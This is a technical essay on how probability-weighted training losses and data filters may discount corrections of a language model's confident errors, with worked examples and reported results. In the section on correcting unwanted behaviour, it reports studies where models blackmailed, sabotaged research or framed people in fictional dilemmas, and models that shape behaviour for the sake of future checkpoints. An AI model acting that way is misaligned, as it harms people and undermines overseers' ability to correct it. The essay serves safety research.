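All these methods treat a wrong label on a question the model gets right the same way as a correction. In the two-answer model with 10% wrong labels, focal loss settles at a probability of 0.69 for the right answer, compared with 0.9 under NLL. Just Train Twice can amplify bad labels far more. Suppose 10% of the examples have wrong labels, another 2% are rare examples with correct labels, and the first model's predictions disagree with the labels in both groups. If each of these examples is counted 20 times when training the second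 model, the wrong labels make up 61% of the total weight and the rare examples 12%. With no wrong labels, the rare examples would make up 29%.

Han and colleagues give this sensitivity to noise as a reason for using two networks. *Learning from Failure* has the same weakness, since a wrong label also produces a high loss in the biased network. Its controlled experiments used clean labels, so they don't show how well the method would work with wrong ones.

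### Selecting text that a language model finds likely

For language models, the score is often perplexity, the exponential of the average NLL per token. Because it is based on an average, one unlikely word raises it more in a short text than in a long one. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 in the seven-token sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra.", and gives each other token 0.95. The perplexity is 2.02, compared with 1.05 if the last word is "Sydney" with a probability of 0.99. In a 500-token article, the same change of word raises the perplexity by less than 1%. Filters that remove high-perplexity text are therefore more likely to remove short factual examples, or texts that are unfamiliar throughout, than long documents with a single unfamiliar fact. Some developers compute perplexity with a separately trained model, whose errors may differ.

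GRAPE, the selection method of Zhang and colleagues, instead compares answers to the same question and keeps the most probable one. One experiment used existing data for 350,400 instructions without filtering the candidates for valid answers. These are the averages over several benchmarks, with the scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, in brackets:

| Model | Least probable answer | Random answer | Most probable answer (GRAPE) |
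|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 (63.2) | 32.8 (63.1) | 35.9 (64.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 (56.1) | 28.1 (57.8) | 31.9 (59.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 (73.2) | 46.1 (73.1) | 48.6 (73.3) |

Most of the gain came from mathematics, code and open-ended requests, while knowledge scores changed little. On another data set, GRAPE also scored about one to two points higher than random selection on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. This is some evidence that GRAPE does not generally entrench false beliefs. But the candidate answers were curated, and many had won earlier comparisons, so probably few of them repeated a misconception.

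Zhang and colleagues also found that training answers can fit a model too closely. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, its average was 29.4, compared with 36.8 with the original data. They attribute the drop to less varied answers.

Work from 2026 tries to balance fit against novelty. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, had 11 teacher models solve 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five student models on each teacher's solutions. The student's average NLL on a teacher's solutions was a mediocre guide to the student's later accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.49. They propose the rank-surprisal ratio

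$$\frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\,100)}{\sum_k -\ln p_k}$$

where the rank is 1 for the student's most likely token, 2 for the next, and so on. The correlation for this ratio was 0.86, although that is for the best of the rank limits they tested. Lower values are better, so the ratio favours tokens that are improbable but still near the top of the student's list. "Canberra" has a rank of 2 and an NLL of 4.6, which gives 0.43, while "Sydney" gives about 100. A token far down the list with a probability of one in a hundred million gives 5.4.

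They then chose one of 33 solutions for each problem and compared the students' accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Student | Random choice | Most probable solution | Lowest rank-surprisal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 70.2% | 73.4% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 23.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 46.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.9% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

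So choosing familiar solutions was only slightly better than choosing at random, and most of the available gain came from solutions that contained something new to the student. But the ratio doesn't measure whether a surprising solution is correct. If a student already gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and a solution ended in "Sydney", that solution's last token would also score 0.43. *MI-Distillation* (2026), which scores how much of a solution's surprise lies within the student's reach, avoids rewarding such errors by choosing only among correct solutions.

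In *LARK*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judge a solution by how quickly the student's loss on it falls, and report consistent gains over other selection methods. In the two-answer model, the loss under NLL falls at speed $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.98 for "Canberra" and 0.0001 for "Sydney". This criterion would therefore also favour the correction, but it would favour a false label with a probability of 0.01 just as strongly.

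### Favouring familiar answers in reinforcement learning

In *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) modify GRPO to give less weight to answers with higher perplexity. They multiply each answer's advantage by $1 - 0.01w$, where $w$ is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's log-perplexity exceeds its group's average. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 54.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they favoured high-perplexity answers instead, about 7% of outputs were garbled, badly formatted or otherwise defective, compared with about 3%.

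This gate is too weak to block a correction. If one answer in a group of 16 is "Canberra" and the rest are "Sydney", $w$ is 3.9 and the reward for "Canberra" shrinks by only 4%. A two-point gain in accuracy is surprisingly large for such small changes, and differences between training runs may account for part of it.

### DPO and the model's original ranking

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has preferred one answer to the other. Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is $-\ln\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and

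$$m = \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Each update raises $\ln\pi(y_w) - \ln\pi(y_l)$ with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. At the start the model equals its frozen copy, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half for every pair. A pair that prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" therefore starts with the same weight whether the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 or 0.99. DPO's weight depends on how the two answers' probabilities have changed since training began, not on their level. It falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

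The DPO loss therefore doesn't show whether training has corrected the ranking. It starts at 0.693 for every pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, it has to fall to 0.49 before "Canberra" becomes as likely as "Sydney", which starts 4.6 higher in log-probability. Long answers can differ by much more. If the preferred answer starts 50 lower, the loss has to fall to 0.007, and by then the pair's weight has dropped from one half to 0.007. In the two-answer model, reversing that pair takes about 146 times as long as reversing "Sydney" and "Canberra". With $\beta = 0.01$, it takes 12 times as long.

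Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking, even on its training data. Models such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr gave the preferred answer the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs on common data sets. Chen and colleagues also worked out where perfect training would end up. If a share $a$ of raters prefers $y_w$, then

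$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 90% of raters prefer "Canberra" and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 3.5 billion, more than enough to overcome a ratio of 1 to 99. If $\beta = 1$, the factor is 9, and "Sydney" stays ahead. On one data set, perfect training would typically have ranked 93% to 99% of pairs correctly, while the real models ranked only 40% to 42% correctly. So in most cases the objective allowed the correction, but training stopped long before reaching it.

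However, a wrong ranking doesn't always mean the model behaves wrongly. Preferred answers are often longer, which lowers their total probability, and the model may never write either answer. When probabilities were adjusted for length, the same models ranked 53% to 54% of pairs correctly. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a test of quality. But when the two answers are short, like "Canberra" and "Sydney", the model says whichever one it ranks higher.

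*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) later identified another cause. It constructs a model with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0, in which raising a single parameter makes the first answer more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The model starts with equal probabilities. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best answer a probability of 0.48. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only five of each other pair, it gives the best answer 0.21, the lowest of the three. No comparison is gated, but training on the frequent pair raises the parameter, which lowers the best answer's probability. The paper's method, AuxDPO, kept the answers in the right order in this case.

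### Weighting preference pairs by probability

Preference data often comes from other models, so it is off-policy. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) makes DPO imitate on-policy training by multiplying each pair's loss by the probabilities of both answers under the current model. In the two-answer model this weight is $p(1-p)$, the same factor that slows ordinary reinforcement learning. For "Canberra" and "Sydney" it is 0.0099. The weight is the same whichever answer the label prefers, so for this pair it slows learning from right and wrong labels equally.

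For longer answers, WPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If one token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.01 and the rest have probability 1, the weight falls by only 4.5%. The standard version also divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the model. This keeps the weight from being low just because many wordings were possible, but the "Canberra" pair still has a weight of about 0.01.

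With 63,000 training pairs from other models, WPO achieved a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than DPO, at 24.4% versus 20.6% for a Mistral model and 33.8% versus 28.2% for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five runs. Scores on MT-bench, a test of multi-turn conversations, hardly changed. Both benchmarks measure general helpfulness, so they are weak evidence about isolated factual errors. Zhou and colleagues also found that using the model's own outputs matters more for rejected answers than for preferred ones. This suits corrections, because the model's rejected answers are samples of its current mistakes, and the preferred answers can come from elsewhere.

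*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO uses the wrong weight. When the answers come from the starting model, the proper weight is the importance ratio, which is the current model's probability divided by the starting model's. Omitting the division, as WPO does, is valid only if the starting model gave every answer the same probability. With the ratio, every pair starts with a weight of 1, so the low initial probability of "Canberra" no longer reduces its weight.

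A pair's weight can also be reduced because its label may be flipped. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lowers the weight of suspect pairs and tests this on simulated preferences with known errors. One version corrected between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, depending on how clear the true preference was, and 98% to 99% of the labels it changed had been wrong. No method could recover flipped labels when the true preference was nearly even, and none recovered the true preferences when 40% of labels were flipped.

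These simulations test errors in the labels, not correct labels that contradict a confident error in the model.

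## Correcting unwanted behaviour with evidence from outside the model

"Sydney" is a factual mistake, but developers also use fine-tuning to correct behaviour, such as flattering users or helping with dangerous requests. The worry that likelihood gates could shield such behaviour rests on four claims:

1. The model shows the unwanted behaviour with high confidence.
2. Examples of the wanted behaviour therefore have a low probability under the model.
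3. The training method discounts examples with a low probability.
4. No other part of training makes up for the lost signal.

A likelihood gate discounts a correction through the training rule itself, so the model doesn't have to intend to resist training. This differs from the behaviour described in a LessWrong post, *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, which notes that models sometimes condition their behaviour on how it will affect later checkpoints, which they in some cases describe as future versions of themselves.

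### Where the argument can fail

Models don't always give unwanted behaviour a high probability. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in 22% of cases on average, so it usually behaved as wanted. If the choice came down to a single token, weighting the training signal by the wanted token's probability would shrink it by only about a fifth. Reinforcement learning would also have plenty of good answers to reward. But a model with a 22% average can still misbehave nearly every time on some prompts, and probability weighting could still filter out corrections there.

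The probability of a wanted answer also depends on the prompt. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured the probability of one fixed refusal, "I can't fulfill that request.", on 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. The log-probability averaged −24.5 on the original prompts and −8.4 on the rewritten ones, so rewriting made the sentence about ten million times as likely. Yet the model gave no detectable refusal to any of the rewritten prompts. The sentence has seven tokens, so these averages correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.03 and 0.30, and a weight equal to $p$ would be ten times as large on the rewritten prompts. The probability of one sentence also understates how often a model refuses, because it can refuse in many other words.

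*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) preserves refusals during fine-tuning by keeping the model's confidence close to that of a safety-aligned reference model, only on a small set of safety-related tokens. If these few tokens largely determine whether a model refuses, a gate that suppresses them can block the correction even when it leaves the rest of the answer at full weight.

Many safety training recipes have no likelihood gate. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a standard one that adds the NLL on refusals of harmful requests to the NLL on ordinary answers. A survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), classes safety tuning as off-policy fine-tuning, which can teach a model things it would not reliably produce by itself. But in *C-ΔΘ* (2026), plain NLL fine-tuning on about 700 refusals, with no ordinary answers mixed in, produced models that passed safety tests on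 harmful requests but refused too many harmless ones to be usable.

Reinforcement learning for safety contains gates. In *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026), a model proposes repairs to its own failures, verifiers score them, and training uses the best ones, partly through a clipped objective. The verifiers provide evidence from outside the model, but they can only score repairs the model proposes.

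### Tests on facts

The closest direct test comes from knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model. It uses a loss that Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They apply PPO's clip to demonstrations by giving every target an advantage of 1. If $r$ is the target's probability divided by its probability under a reference copy of the model, the update follows

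$$r\,\nabla\ln p \ \text{ if } r \le 1+\epsilon, \qquad 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

This gate responds to the change in a probability, not its level. "Canberra" starts with the full NLL push, but with $\epsilon = 0.28$ the push stops once its probability passes 0.0128. The push resumes when the trainer updates the reference copy. If each update allows a full 28% rise, "Canberra" needs 16 such rises to reach one half. If the reference copy never changes, the correction gets no further push from its own example.

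Zhu and colleagues tested this on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model scored 11.3% on AIME 2024 before training, 13.0% after training with a frozen reference, 22.5% with a reference updated every four steps, and 22.1% with plain NLL. Freezing the reference therefore blocked most of the learning, but updating it avoided this.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on answers that had won comparisons for helpfulness. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, clipped training gave a win rate of 11.4%, compared with 17.9% for NLL. Doubling the number of clipped training steps raised the win rate to 17.4%, which suggests that clipping slowed learning. After further training with DPO, the model from the shorter clipped run had the highest win rate, at 36.4%, compared with 26.5% for the NLL model. These tests measure general helpfulness, so they provide little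 evidence about correcting a specific unwanted behaviour.

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the clipped loss to edit 1,000 facts, one after another, in Llama 3 8B. The new answers came from COUNTERFACT, a set of deliberately false statements, so the edits are a good test of whether training can override a confident belief, although success here means learning something untrue. A second stage used GRPO to reward the new answers.

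| Training | New answer given | New answer given to a rephrased question | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.8% | 52.85 |
| NLL | 1.4% | 0.3% | 50.31 |
| Clipped loss | 3.3% | 1.8% | 54.40 |
| Clipped loss, then GRPO | 67.1% | 53.4% | 50.25 |

Neither loss alone taught the model to give the new answers, so clipping can't be the main obstacle. Looser clipping still made more edits succeed, though it also did more damage to unrelated facts. Updating the reference less often made fewer edits succeed, which Li and colleagues attribute to clipping blocking too many updates. These results are direct evidence that a likelihood gate can hinder a factual change.

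The GRPO stage also depended on the editing stage. On another set of facts, GRPO alone raised success only from 2.8% to 5.2%, but GRPO after a standard editing method raised it from 16.6% to 62.9%. Editing probably made the new answers likely enough for the model to sample them.

The old beliefs didn't disappear entirely. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for consistency, the model sometimes gave the new answer and then corrected it back to the old one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on an updated fact can give the new answer but still judge both the old and new answers correct. A test of a correction should therefore have the model judge answers as well as produce them.

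Some editing methods add their own weighting based on the model's confidence. *DynEdit* (2026) gives more editing steps to parts of the new text where the original model has high entropy and fewer to parts where it is confident. An edit that contradicts a confident prediction could therefore get too few steps.

The experiments with DFT, EAFT and similar losses mostly measure skills such as mathematics and code, not refusals, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or unlearning. DFT did not improve results on Natural Questions, and EAFT is, according to its paper, unsuited to overriding a model's beliefs. Both points support the worry that these losses can filter out corrections, but neither comes from a test of unwanted behaviour.

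To test this directly on sycophancy, researchers could collect prompts on which a model endorses a user's false claim in at least 99 of 100 samples, and write honest replies to them. They would train copies of the model on these replies with NLL, DFT, EAFT and the clipped loss, trying several learning rates for each. Tracking the probability of honest replies throughout training would help distinguish a slow-down from a lock-in. The training data should also include false replies to prompts that the model already handles well, to measure how much protection each gate provides. The worry would be justified if the gated copies stayed more sycophantic than the NLL copies on new prompts, even when both had forgotten equally little.

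### Corrections in text the model finds plausible

Trainers can correct a model's misbehaviour by demonstrating the wanted behaviour in a different situation from the one where the model misbehaves. Kutasov and colleagues first trained on about 10,000 dilemmas much like the test, in which the assistant acted well, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also contained good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Another data set, in which users face a dilemma and the assistant advises them, worked about as well with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like dilemmas.

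They also trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Such texts might get past a likelihood gate because they resemble what the model saw in pretraining. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 when asked for Australia's capital, but 0.6 after "The Australian parliament meets in". DFT would then give the word 60 times as much weight in the sentence about parliament as in the answer about the capital. Training on that sentence may not correct the answer, though, because that depends on how the model connects the two facts. *The Future of Facts* reviews research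 on knowledge editing which shows that edited facts often fail to carry over to questions they logically answer.

Kutasov and colleagues didn't compare gated losses, so it is unknown how much of the benefit a gate would preserve. One of their results suggests it might remove some. A system prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals made misbehaviour more common, but training on good responses reduced later misbehaviour more when this prompt preceded them. The prompt presumably made the good responses less likely, so plain fine-tuning would make larger updates toward them, and a gate would shrink those larger updates.

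In the *EtCon* experiments, the model wrote its own plausible reasoning toward a new fact, and the trainer inserted the exact answer at the end, even though the model gave that answer a low probability. Training on the answer alone made slightly more edits succeed but did much more damage to the model's knowledge of unrelated facts. The model's own reasoning therefore seems to have limited side effects more than it helped the model learn the fact.

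### Checking labels against a small trusted set

A gate based only on the model's probabilities can't distinguish a correction from a wrong label that is equally unlikely. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in image classification, where a data set can contain both wrong labels and rare classes.

A verifier, where one exists, can determine whether an answer is correct, for instance by running a program or comparing a number with a known answer. But verifiers have gaps and errors. In the *EtCon* experiments, removing the penalty for extra text led the model to give both the old and the new answer, which earned the reward. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting responses with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and got worse results than when they only checked the action.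 They think the preference model, like Claude, was poor at judging what was appropriate in these dilemmas.

Ren and colleagues instead use a small set of examples with trusted labels. At each step, they work out whether training on an example would reduce the loss on the trusted set. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the weight of example $i$ is

$$w_i \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \nabla L_{\text{trusted}} \cdot \nabla \ell_i\bigr)$$

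where $\ell_i$ is the example's loss and $L_{\text{trusted}}$ the average loss on the trusted set. Examples whose gradients point the same way as the trusted gradient gain weight, and those that point the opposite way get none. The weights in each batch then add up to 1.

If the trusted set contains the right answer about Australia, that answer's gradient with respect to the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney" is −0.99. A training label of "Canberra" has the same gradient, so the product of the two gradients is 0.98 and the label gets a large weight. A training label of "Sydney" has a gradient of 0.01, so the product is negative and the label gets no weight. If the trusted label is wrong, the method drops "Canberra" instead. If the trusted set contains nothing related to Australia, the product mostly reflects chance overlaps between the gradients.

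They tested the method on CIFAR images with 40% wrong labels. In the first test, the wrong labels were spread over all classes and the trusted set had 1,000 images. In the second, every wrong label named the same class, and the trusted set had only 10 images per class.

| Training | Spread errors, 10 classes | Spread errors, 100 classes | Same wrong class, 10 classes | Same wrong class, 100 classes |
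|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0% | 50.7% | 59.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7% | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.2% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 58.0% | 69.5% | 36.6% |
| Weights from the trusted set | 86.9% | 61.3% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

Random weights did almost as well when the errors were spread over ten classes, so most of that gain did not come from identifying bad labels. The trusted set helped much more when the errors were all in the same direction, as they are with a shared misconception. In the ten-class version of that test, a total of 15 trusted images brought the method within about two points of its best result. With no wrong labels, however, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training, because a small trusted set represents the full data imperfectly. Training also takes about three times as long.

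Later work keeps this approach but tries to relax its requirements. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) analyses a general version that adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for every example. *Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) notes that needing clean labels limits the method's use, and describes a variant that uses "pseudo-clean" data instead. If the model's own predictions determine which data count as clean, its confident errors can enter the trusted set.

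### Comparing the model with a reference model

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, replaced the trusted labels with a second model trained on held-out data. Their method, RHO-LOSS, scores each example by

$$-\ln p_{\text{current}}(y) + \ln p_{\text{reference}}(y)$$

and trains on the highest-scoring ones. The first term is large if the model hasn't learned the label, and the second reduces the score if the reference model can't predict it either. They derived the score with Bayes' rule as an estimate of how much an example would improve predictions on the held-out data. It is also the gap between teacher and student that on-policy distillation uses as an advantage, but applied to labels from the data.

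| Label | Probability under the current model | Probability under the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that the reference predicts | 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Correction that the reference also gets wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Random bad label | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad label that the reference predicts | 0.01 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Right answer the model already gives | 0.99 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

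The score separates corrections from random errors, but it depends entirely on the reference. If a misconception runs through the held-out data, the method treats it as worth learning. The method is also designed to give low scores to examples unlike the held-out data, so it can drop a rare correction.

On Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images with noisy labels, RHO-LOSS matched the accuracy of ordinary training in one eighteenth of the steps and reached a final accuracy 2% higher. The reference model was only 62% accurate, so even a weak one can help. *No Train No Gain* (2023) points out that computation doesn't fall as much as the number of steps, since trainers must also train the reference model, run it on all the data and score every candidate batch.

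*Rho-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) applied the same score to single tokens. The researchers trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. They then continued the pretraining of two other models on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, using only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest scores. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 21.6% to 38.1% for the smaller model and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the larger one. These gains don't come only from avoiding noise, because the reference model also passes on information from its better training data.

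The reference in these experiments began as a copy of the same base model. If the base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.01 and the curated text never mentions Australia's capital, the reference probably gives it about 0.01 too, and the correction scores about zero. Lin and colleagues also tried a version without curated data, which improved results by up to 3.3% but doesn't bring in outside evidence. Training a suitable reference takes high-quality data for each task, so a later method, *ssToken* (2025), aims to select tokens more practically.

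### Auditing what a gate removes

Developers can check a gate before relying on it. They record the probability that the untrained model gives to each target, then have people with reliable sources judge both the target and the model's own preferred answer. Suppose they do this for 10,000 short factual answers and find the following:

| Target's probability | Only the label is right (correction) | Only the model is right (bad label) | Both are right | Both are wrong |
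|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 120 | 60 | 300 | 20 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 150 | 40 | 800 | 10 |
| Above 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8,480 | 20 |

A cut-off at 0.1 removes 60 of the 100 bad labels, but also 120 of the 270 corrections. The share of wrong labels in the data falls from 1.5% to 0.7%, so a developer who looked only at label quality would call the cut-off a success. In the 300 cases where both answers are right, the answers mostly differ in wording, and losing these cases does little harm.

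For a gate that shrinks updates, the developer adds up weights instead of counting examples. If targets with probabilities below 0.1 average 0.02 and those from 0.1 to 0.5 average 0.25, DFT keeps 15% of the weight on corrections and 11% on bad labels, so it reduces both by nearly the same proportion.

Other data could give the opposite result. When Mindermann and colleagues deliberately corrupted labels, the examples with the highest loss were overwhelmingly the corrupted ones. On such data, a cut-off would remove far more bad labels than corrections.

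For the audit, the developer can check a random sample of 200 of the 500 removed examples, which would estimate the share of corrections among all 500 to within about six percentage points. The developer also needs to sample the examples that the gate keeps, to find out how many corrections survive. For behaviour such as refusals, the developer should sample many answers to each prompt, since the probability of one fixed wording can be misleading. Breaking the results down by subject can reveal isolated errors that an average would hide.

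The judges' errors must be independent of the model's. Suppose the developer uses another language model as the judge, and it makes the same mistake as the first model in 40 of the 120 removed corrections. The judge then counts those 40 as bad labels. The totals change from 120 corrections and 60 bad labels to 80 corrections and 100 bad labels, and a harmful gate appears useful.

Once the developer knows which removed examples are corrections, they can give those examples full weight in training and keep the gate on for unchecked data. Many gates assign different weights as the model learns, so the developer should repeat the audit during training.
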